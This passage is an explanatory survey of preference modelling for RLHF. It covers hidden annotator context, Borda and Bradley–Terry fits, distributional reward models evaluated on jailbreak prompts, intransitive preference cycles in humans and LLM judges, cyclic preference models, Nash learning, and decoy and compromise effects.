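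Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals the average, across contexts, of a reply's percentile among all the replies. An annotator therefore contributes how highly she ranks a reply, but not how strongly she prefers it to the next one. This gives too little weight to the students who need the grant, but it has the advantage of stopping a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the result, an outcome that Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be quite dangerous.

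### What pairwise choices leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whatever its loss function, can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two replies, A and B, with A worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so A is better on average. Half the annotators prefer B in both cases, so the data are identical and any method must give the wrong answer for at least one population.

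Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the same conclusion for annotators who choose noisily, as long as the data don't record who gave which answer. They also prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers generally doesn't follow a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators choose A over B and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, and the other half are indifferent among all three. Together they choose A over B and B over C 62.5 percent of the time each, and A over C 70 percent of the time, whereas the product rule would require 73.5 percent.

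When the pool doesn't follow Bradley–Terry, the scores also depend on how often each reply appears in the data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups rate three replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If 2 percent of the sampled replies are reply 3 and the rest are split evenly between replies 1 and 2, the fit ranks reply 2 first. If the share of reply 3 rises to 4 percent, reply 1 moves ahead. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same shares wouldn't change either ranking.

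In another example, one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the same average utility, which is higher than that of medium ones, but the fit ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. But with their numbers, the medium summary beats each of the others only 50.3 percent of the time, so training with a penalty for drift would barely favor it. The effect is much larger if annotators never make mistakes, because the medium summary then wins two-thirds of its comparisons.

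Shirali and colleagues looked for the same problems in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was only the second or third choice in each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else). Average utility was highest for the last answer, "not at all likely". Moderately changing how often each answer was sampled also changed the Borda winner. But the researchers had to estimate the utilities from the share of each group that gave each answer, with a Luce-type formula, so the average-utility ranking depends on that formula.

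Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of annotator answers every comparison, their loss recovers the policy that maximizes average utility, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the others. Using them would require training a separate reward model for each type.

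*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses how long annotators take to answer. It relies on a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until she reaches a decision, and a larger difference in utility makes her decide faster. In the recipe example, the annotators with an allergy at home would choose B almost at once, while the others would hesitate before choosing A. Under this model, the paper's estimator recovers the average strength of preference even when nobody knows who gave which answer. The estimator therefore depends on response time reflecting strength of preference in the same way for everyone. But an annotator might also be slow because the reply is long or because she reads slowly.

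### Scoring replies with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, which is to detect hidden context instead of trying to recover average utility. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and the probability of choosing a over b is

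Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

This is Thurstone's 1927 Case III, with a network supplying the scale values and spreads. A second version divides each reply's probability among ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak. In both versions, a wide distribution is supposed to mean that annotators' reactions vary, and more data won't necessarily narrow it.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A network trained on the combined data isn't given the standard used for each pair, so the standard is hidden context. In the original data, however, the networks could infer it from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

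To measure the hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in utility that the replies explained. The version with means and standard deviations gave 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the combination. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their estimates of the hidden context in each dataset differed considerably, so the measure is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute figure.

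The researchers next tested the networks on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each network scored a harmful answer above a safe refusal. For ordinary prompts, they measured how often its scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful reply.

| Training data | How the network scores a reply | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
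|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined | Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined | Mean and standard deviation, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined | Ten scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined | Ten scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

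A harmful answer tends to have a wide distribution of scores, because it does well by one standard and badly by the other. Judging each reply by the bottom of its range therefore penalizes harmful answers, and all of the improvement came from doing this. When the researchers used the means instead, both distributional networks preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary reward model did. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores.

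The same caution would be a mistake in the recipe example. If A's utility is 0 for everyone, B is worth −1 to 60 percent of annotators and 5 to the rest. Because B's lowest utility is below A's, a cautious developer would leave out the allergy warnings and, for the same reason, the Pell Grant. The developer can infer from a wide distribution that people disagree about a reply, but not whether the reply is dangerous or essential to some of them.

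### Respecting the majority

The Borda count can rank a reply below one that it beats, so Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works as well as it does. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of replies to a prompt, though different people can label different pairs and the labels can form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that a reply that beats all the others gets the highest score, and that if the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

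With n replies, a reply that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and every other reply has fewer because it has lost at least once. In a complete ranking, the replies have n − 1, n − 2, and so on down to zero wins, so sorting them by wins recovers the ranking. The Borda count gives the wrong order when a narrow win counts for less than a wide one, which can't happen with one label per pair because every win counts the same.

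But the majority in this theorem is just one label per pair, so the theorem guarantees only that the scores respect the labels, which may not reflect what most people prefer. In the example with replies A, B and C, A would beat both others in a large enough poll. If the developer instead collects one label for each pair from randomly chosen annotators, A and B each have a 36 percent chance of winning both of their comparisons, so the scores will put B first as often as A.

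A reward model also pools similar replies to different prompts. If a thousand prompts each have three replies resembling A, B and C, the network is trained on about 600 labels that favor the A-like reply over the B-like one and 400 that favor the reverse. This recovers the frequencies and therefore the Borda order. The theorem assumes a separate score for every reply, which rules out this kind of pooling.

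Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This ranks replies by how many others they beat, a voting method known as the Copeland rule. In the three-reply example, A ranks first with two wins, B second with one, and C last with none. Dong and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also make it respect majorities.

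Neither change helps the cooks with an allergy at home. A 60 percent majority still prefers the recipe without warnings, and after the developer replaces the labels with the majority's choice, the data no longer show any disagreement.

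## Intransitive cycles

More data averages out chance reversals in annotators' choices, but it only strengthens the evidence for a real cycle. Suppose annotators choose reply A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No three scores can agree with all of those majorities, so a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit all three, and its errors depend on how often each pair was compared.

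### Fitting scores to a cycle

If every pair appears equally often, the three scores are equal, as they were for the annotator's cycle about the deposit. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if nobody had a preference.

Suppose nobody ever compares C with A. Annotators choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, so the fitted worths are 4, 2 and 1. The model then predicts that A beats C at 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time, but the true rate is 33 percent. The developer would have no warning of this error, because the model matches both observed pairs exactly.

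Whichever pair is missing determines the ranking. Without A against B the order is B, C, A, and without B against C it is C, A, B. For the cases in between, let m be the number of C–A comparisons for every comparison of A with B, and let B and C meet as often as A and B do. The fit places B midway between the other two, at a distance g from each, and A's actual wins must equal its predicted wins:

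2/3 + m/3 = σ(g) + m · σ(2g)

| C–A comparisons for every A–B comparison | Fitted order | Predicted p(A,C) | True p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 80% | 33% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 74% | 33% |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 58% | 33% |
| 1 | Three-way tie | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | C, B, A | 43% | 33% |

If the reference model is equally likely to write any of the three replies and the penalty for drift has a strength of 0.5, a chatbot trained on the first row's scores writes A 76 percent of the time and C only 5 percent, although annotators prefer C to A. In the balanced row, training leaves these probabilities equal.

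Data could easily be uneven in this way. In the deposit example, A was the easiest reply to read and C the most accurate. If a chatbot rarely produces both extremes for the same prompt, annotators will rarely compare them.

### How one person can produce a cycle

The employer who ignored small gaps in IQ was following a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky, who gave the rule that name, tested it with five gambles, each offering some chance of a cash prize and otherwise nothing.

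| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each step down the list gives up 25 cents of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. Under the rule, a person takes the gamble with the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise takes the bigger prize. With a threshold of 2/24, she chooses a over b and b over d, because the differences in chance are small enough to ignore. But a and d are 3/24 apart, so she chooses d over a. Five of the ten sets of three gambles produce a cycle.

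In Tversky's other explanation, the additive difference model, she weighs the difference in prize against the difference in chance, ignoring neither, but a difference need not count in proportion to its size. Suppose a prize advantage of k steps counts for 2.5k, while an advantage in chance of k steps counts for k². She then takes the larger prize when the gambles are one step apart (2.5 against 1) or two (5 against 4), and the better chance when they are three steps apart (9 against 7.5) or four (16 against 10). These are the same ten choices that the threshold produced. If both advantages counted in proportion to their size, she would favor the same one at every distance, and there would be no cycle.

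In both models, the person compares the options one attribute at a time. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each reply separately and then subtracts, so it can't reproduce the cycles that either model can produce. Prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Tversky later developed with Daniel Kahneman, also values each gamble separately. It treats ignoring small differences as a simplification people make before valuing the gambles, but the additive difference model would be much harder to reconcile with it.

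### Whether people's cycles are real

Tversky first had 18 students choose three times between each pair of neighboring gambles and three times between a and e. Eight of them mostly chose the larger prize between neighbors and the better chance of winning between a and e. He invited those eight back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose 20 times between each of the ten pairs, with unrelated choices mixed in. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he had picked these students expecting cycles, the result could show that some people have cyclic preferences but not how common they are.

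*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne identified an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a valid test, they found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight people.

Regenwetter and colleagues then questioned weak stochastic transitivity itself, since someone whose ranking changes from day to day can violate it without ever having a cycle. They tested the triangle inequality instead, and it fitted at least six of the eight. In many other sets of human and animal choices, violations were no more common than a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce by chance.

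They also distrust studies that only count cycles. Suppose someone compares 102 options in pairs, and all her choices fit a single ranking except for one reversed pair. If the reversed options are two places apart in the ranking, she has one cycle of three options. If they are the first and the last, she has 100 such cycles, although changing one answer would make her choices transitive in either case.

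Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is underwhelming but thinks the triangle inequality can't settle whether preferences are transitive. He imagines two people who each answer all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. The first switches among three rankings, as Jim's advisor did. The second chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds, and makes the opposite choices in the other 34. Their choice frequencies differ by at most one percentage point, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Yet only the second person's choices form cycles, and they do so in every round. Nobody kept Tversky's data round by round, so we can't tell which person his students resembled.

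Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model. Within each round a person has fixed true preferences, which may or may not be cyclic, and she gives the wrong answer about a pair with probability e. If she sees the same pair twice in a round, she contradicts herself when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has a probability of

2e(1 − e)

Contradictions in 32 percent of rounds would therefore mean an error rate of 20 percent. The rate can differ between pairs, and the calculation doesn't assume that her preferences are transitive. A researcher can then use the error rates to work out how often each pattern of three answers should appear if she has a given set of preferences.

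In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, a person chooses A over B in 79.5 percent of 200 rounds, B over C in 60 percent, and C over A in 59.5 percent. These figures just satisfy the triangle inequality, but the person makes all three choices in 71 rounds. If the person drew a new ranking for every choice, as Regenwetter and colleagues assume, that pattern should appear in about 55 rounds. A true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person's true preferences form this cycle in 66 percent of rounds and rank the options A, C, B in the rest, with errors about a fifth of the time. The best version without cycles predicts the pattern in only 49 rounds. Birnbaum also presents evidence that real people's answers are not independent in the way that Regenwetter and colleagues' test requires.

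In 2014, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober instead compared each transitivity condition with a model that allows any choice frequencies. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the same data. The table lists the results for Tversky's eight participants.

| Analysis | Condition | People out of eight who violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky (1969) | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
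| Iverson and Falmagne (1985) | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) | Triangle inequality | At most 2 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | Triangle inequality | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues (2024) | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |

Part of the disagreement arises because a goodness-of-fit test rejects the transitive model only if the data clearly contradict it, and 20 choices per pair are often too few to do that. For five of the eight people, a model that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and one that violates it both fit acceptably. Bayes factors compare the models directly, which seems better here.

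Across four later experiments with versions of the same gambles, Bayes factors gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20 percent of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. Ranyard and colleagues counted a ratio of a little over 3 to 1 as strong, which is not an especially high threshold.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed all five experiments using precise versions of Tversky's two explanations. For two-thirds of the people about whom they could make a prediction, the best-fitting model predicted a cycle and fitted well. For about 20 percent of all participants, the additive difference model did clearly better than the threshold model. So a minority of people probably have stable cycles over gambles designed to produce them. This doesn't show how often annotators have cycles over chatbot replies, which may be further apart in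 overall quality than neighboring gambles but also differ in many more ways.

Even if cycles were rare, that wouldn't prove that people have transitive preferences. As described earlier, someone who has no ranking and compares fresh impressions each time produces a cycle at most 30 percent of the time. Rubinstein and Segal show that this maximum falls to 25 percent if she compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and each time remembers her impression of the reply carried over from the previous comparison. If her impressions of all three replies are equally likely to fall anywhere on the same scale, she produces a cycle only one time in twelve. An experimenter would then see transitive answers about 92 percent of the time and might easily credit her with a ranking she doesn't have.

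### Cycles from pooling transitive people

A dataset can contain a cycle even if no individual annotator's preferences do. The two-thirds cycle could come from three equal groups, one ranking the replies A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. This is Condorcet's paradox again, except that the rankings come from different people instead of from one advisor on different days.

A reward model trained on unlabeled votes can't distinguish this group from a single person whose preferences form a cycle, but the difference matters a lot to the chatbot's users. Everyone in the group has a favorite reply, and a chatbot could provide it if it knew who was asking. A person with a firm cycle has no favorite, because whichever reply she gets, she would prefer another.

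Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examine when a reward model can represent a group's preferences. They require only that the reply preferred by the majority in each pair gets the higher score, and they assume nothing about how scores become probabilities. If no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

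Checking replies three at a time is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens a cycle of any length.

Cycles of three needn't be common. When Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three replies at random, about 6 percent of the resulting groups had a cycle. But they also prove that with at least three annotators, the chance of finding a cycle somewhere among n replies is at least

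1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of replies grows, a cycle becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. The theorem assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a Luce model, which amounts to ranking replies in the order in which the alarm clocks described earlier would ring. For any two replies, the chance that a given clock rings first follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In a large enough population with unequal scores, the majorities would therefore agree with the scores and there would be no cycle. (If the scores are all equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, which equal scores represent correctly.)

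The cycles appear because, as a panel of fixed size judges more replies, many of them nearly tied, some of its majorities eventually conflict by chance. A reward model that smooths out these conflicts could match the population's preferences better than the panel's majorities do. Condorcet's three groups are a more serious problem because polling more people from them would only confirm the cycle.

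### Cycles in language models' judgments

Language models now often replace annotators in judging which of two replies is better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three such judges, all older models by now, on long answers to questions. GPT-4o preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A in 4.7 percent of testable cases, Llama-4 Scout in 12.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3 percent.

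Jahan and colleagues count only "testable" triples, which changes the cycle rate expected by chance. They leave out triples in which B beats both A and C, because no result between A and C could then complete a cycle. A judge that decided each comparison by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of all triples, but in a third of the testable ones. Leaving out triples in which B loses to both as well would raise the figure to half. All three judges are far more consistent than a coin toss.

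Llama-4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly three times as many cycles as GPT-4o but predicted human preferences almost as well, agreeing with human choices 68 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4o. Some of these two models' cycles may come from the order of the answers, since swapping the two answers lowered their accuracy by nearly two points.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) controlled for layout in a much larger experiment. Seven open-weight models did four tasks with 50 items each. They had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models saw every pair several times in each order under each of four wordings of the instructions.

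The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and took them three at a time. Whenever the highest of the three beat the lowest less often than strong transitivity requires, they recorded the shortfall. Random variation alone produces some shortfalls, so for a baseline they fitted a curve that turns gaps in average win rate into choice probabilities. They required only that a wider gap never lowers the probability. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed ones.

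The real shortfalls were significantly larger for nearly every model and task, and remained so when each wording and each order was analyzed separately. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The size of the effect varied widely. With wording and order held fixed, the average excess over the baseline was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas, 1 point for Gemma 4 31B on jokes, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many comparisons, even a tiny excess can be statistically significant.

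The test doesn't fully support Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the results, because its baseline covers only models with independent, identically distributed errors. Thurstone's Case III also has one fixed ranking and independent errors, but its error variance can differ between items, so it can violate strong transitivity. Most violations of strong transitivity are not cycles. The baseline also approximates the true scores with average win rates, which works best when the scores are close together.

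Their own explanation is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the language model in effect draws one of up to five sets of scores, then either follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that set or picks between the two options with equal probability. They summarize each fit by an effective number of score sets, which is 2 if two sets have equal weight and close to 1 if one set has nearly all the weight.

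On the car dilemmas, this number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human answers. The largest component of the human answers, with 59 percent of the weight, mostly favored sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 percent, favored sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single set of scores resembled the largest human component.

Several sets of scores also appear when the question has a correct answer, so each set is not necessarily a separate system of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two sets and forty-first in the most heavily weighted one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The fit alone can't distinguish confusion from a conflict of values, and they acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look the same.

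The paper tested whether the extra scores were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices between them. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. The gains on jokes and cities were small or absent. The paper attributes this to the models having nearly a single set of scores on those tasks, but its own estimates show more than one set for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities.

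Gemma 4 failed the transitivity test on the car dilemmas, but fitting the mixture produced only one set of scores for it, so the fit provides no evidence that it was switching between rankings. Some inconsistencies are also impossible for any mixture of Bradley–Terry models to reproduce. Such a mixture is still a random-ordering model, so it must satisfy the triangle inequality. It could reproduce Condorcet's two-thirds cycle but not the annotator's firm cycle about the deposit.

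### Models that can represent a cycle

A network that takes both replies as input together can learn any pattern of preferences, including a cycle of firm preferences. But to compare K replies, it has to process every pair, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a general preference model, which processes each reply once and represents it as a list of numbers instead of a single score.

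In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a circle, and the log-odds of choosing one reply over another are a constant k times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If the angles from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A are each 120 degrees, the sine is 0.866 for all three pairs. With k = 0.8, the log-odds are 0.69, so A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two-thirds. Increasing k brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

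Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets whose preferences always form a cycle, for example by favoring honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. The general preference model predicted every choice correctly. The Bradley–Terry model predicted 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 percent correctly. They describe this as no better than random guessing, but that is true only of the third dataset. Any ranking of three replies gets at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so if every cycle contributes all three pairs, a model that gives each reply a single score can predict at most 67 percent correctly.

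The circle has a weakness of its own. Suppose a fourth reply, D, is better than all three replies in the cycle. To beat them all, D would need A, B and C to lie within the half circle ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. More dimensions solve this particular case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there are still cycles that leave no room for a reply that beats them all. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the general preference model:

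log-odds of choosing i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic term

A high enough score puts D above the others, while the cyclic term describes the choices among A, B and C.

All three kinds of model were trained on the same comparisons and tested on RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the best of four replies. The table gives the average accuracy with two underlying language models.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
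|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The general preference model beats Bradley–Terry in only one of its four results, by half a point. The hybrid leads by 0.6 to 1.7 points, but results vary by a similar amount between training setups. When Huang and colleagues removed a constraint from the four-dimensional hybrid on Llama, its average rose by 0.58 points to 71.25 percent, higher than any figure in the table. They also emphasize the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry is two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

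These gaps are weak evidence for or against cycles. RewardBench 2 assumes that some replies are better than the rest, so a model can get full marks with a single score per reply, and being able to represent a cycle doesn't directly help. The hybrid's gains, if they are real, may come from its extra parameters or their effect on training. Its cyclic term may also capture some ordinary ranking, since Huang and colleagues found that the numbers behind it had a nonzero average, whereas a purely cyclic term requires an average of zero. A proper test on human data would need triples in which the same people had judged all three pairs, preferably more than once.

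The differences were larger between chatbots trained with the preference models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the best chatbot trained with the hybrid won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 40.9 percent with Bradley–Terry. However, the hybrid's chatbot also used a new training procedure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preference model alone.

### Choosing a reply when none is best

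A model can represent a cycle perfectly without determining what the chatbot should write. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which treats this choice as a game between two chatbots, each trying to write replies that people will prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the two-thirds cycle, this policy writes each reply a third of the time.

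When a cycle is less symmetrical, Bradley–Terry and the Nash policy can favor different responses. Suppose people choose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent, and C over A 60 percent. A has the most total wins, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first if the data are balanced. But the Nash policy produces C two-thirds of the time and A only one-sixth of the time. A chatbot that always produced A would usually lose to one that always produced C. B is the only response that usually beats C, but it is risky because it loses to A 90 percent of the time.

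Liu and colleagues see this mixing of replies as an advantage over ordinary RLHF, which tends to settle on a single reply when the penalty for drift is weak. It is an advantage for Condorcet's three groups, because each group gets its favorite a third of the time. But when one person's preferences form a stable cycle, the Nash policy amounts to picking a reply at random.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy mixes replies exactly when no single reply beats all the others. In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle, but a fourth wins 53, 52 and 51 percent of comparisons against them, so the Nash policy always produces the fourth. Nash learning does no better for the cooks with an allergy at home. The recipe without warnings wins 60 percent of comparisons, so without a penalty for drift, Nash learning would always leave the warnings out.

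## Effects of the other options on offer

In a cycle, choices between pairs of replies conflict with one another, even when only two replies are offered at a time. In a menu effect, adding or removing a third reply changes the choice between the other two. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied three menu effects closely, and random utility models can accommodate some of them better than others.

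### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Suppose a listener picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60 percent of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony, which he likes exactly as much as the first. Under Luce's axiom, the three recordings have values in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so he should now pick Debussy only 43 percent of the time. He seems much more likely to keep picking Debussy about 60 percent of the time and split the rest between the two Beethovens. The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection of this kind to Luce's axiom in 1960, and Tversky studied this similarity effect in 1972.

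The similarity effect violates IIA, because Debussy goes from being 1.5 times as likely as the first Beethoven to being three times as likely when the second Beethoven is added. But a random-ordering model can fit it. On 60 percent of occasions the listener ranks Debussy first, and on the other 40 percent he ranks both Beethovens above Debussy, in either order. In Thurstone's terms, the errors for the two Beethovens are almost perfectly correlated, so a mood that makes him like one more also makes him like the other more. Bradley–Terry can't represent this because its errors are independent, which gives the second Beethoven a separate chance of beating Debussy.

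The attraction effect is harder to explain. Suppose an annotator compares two replies about treating a burn. Reply A is more accurate and reply B is easier to read, and she picks each half the time. The software then adds reply D, a little less accurate and a little harder to read than A, but still more accurate than B. She hardly ever picks D, but A looks better beside it, and she now picks A 60 percent of the time, B 38 percent and D 2 percent. Researchers call A the target, B the competitor and D the decoy. Luce remarked in 1977 that no data yet contradicted regularity, the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Huber, Payne and Puto published the attraction effect, which violates regularity, in 1982.

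Adding D raised A's share from 50 to 60 percent, which breaks regularity, so no random-ordering model can fit these figures unless the rankings depend on the menu. A milder attraction effect might break only IIA. If A's share had fallen to 48 percent and B's to 40, the ratio would still have moved in A's favor, but neither share would have risen.

The annotator's change of mind about the swimming replies was a compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989: an option benefits from lying between two extremes. Suppose she picks the short reply over the medium one 60 percent of the time. When the very long reply is also available, she picks the short and medium replies 40 percent of the time each and the very long one 20 percent. She now picks the short and medium replies equally often, which breaks IIA, but the medium reply's share hasn't risen, so regularity holds.

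A random-ordering model can fit these numbers, but only with rather strange rankings. The short reply lost 20 points, so on the occasions that account for this loss, she must rank the very long reply first, the short one second and the medium one last. Someone who cared mainly about length would be unlikely to put both extremes above the middle. No random-ordering model can fit the strong form of the effect, in which the medium reply's own share rises.

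| Effect | Choices between two options | Choices after the addition | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Debussy 60%, Beethoven 40% | Debussy 60%, Beethovens 20% each | Broken | Satisfied |
| Attraction | A 50%, B 50% | A 60%, B 38%, decoy 2% | Broken | Broken |
| Compromise, weak form | Short 60%, medium 40% | Short 40%, medium 40%, very long 20% | Broken | Satisfied |
| Compromise, strong form | Short 60%, medium 40% | Short 45%, medium 50%, very long 5% | Broken | Broken |

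Violations of regularity are more informative than violations of IIA when the choices come from a group. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) explains that if everyone's choices satisfy regularity, the pooled choices must too, because each pooled frequency is an average of individual ones. So if the same mix of annotators sees every menu and their pooled choices violate regularity, at least one annotator's own choices must violate it. Pooled choices can violate IIA just because people disagree. For example, if 60 percent of listeners always buy Debussy and the rest always buy Beethoven, the similarity pattern appears even though adding a recording never changes anyone's taste.

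### How robust the effects are

In 2006 Rieskamp and colleagues surveyed the evidence and called the attraction effect highly robust. They documented no other violation of regularity. In 2014, however, Frederick and colleagues reported effects that were weak, inconsistent or reversed, as did Yang and Lynn. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect can be suppressed when people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, fail to notice that the target is better than the decoy, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

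This reply doesn't explain all the later failures. In 2018 and 2022 Spektor and colleagues found reversed effects with shapes arranged in a triangle on a screen. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues offered people a choice of real movies, met all of Huber's conditions, and found no effect.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) proposes that the decoy must also lose more clearly to the target than to the competitor when people compare the options in pairs. A decoy can be worse than the target on both attributes and still not meet this condition. For example, if people judge rectangles by area, a decoy that is smaller than both other rectangles may lose to each about equally often.

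Participants judged which rectangle had the largest area, or which star-like figure would need the least extra sand to become a square. In pairs, their accuracy was 18 percentage points higher against the target than against the competitor for stars, but only 8.5 points higher for rectangles. Other participants then saw three shapes arranged in a triangle. Of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, the target received 53.7 percent with stars and 50.0 percent with rectangles.

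These results support the proposed condition, but the stars were also used in a different, harder task than the rectangles. Rectangles did show some asymmetry in pairs, so the condition alone doesn't explain why they produced no effect. The researchers suspect that the triangular layout weakened it. The star results violate IIA, because the ratio between the same two shapes changed with the decoy. We can't tell from this measure whether regularity also failed, because it leaves out how often people would have chosen each shape without a decoy.

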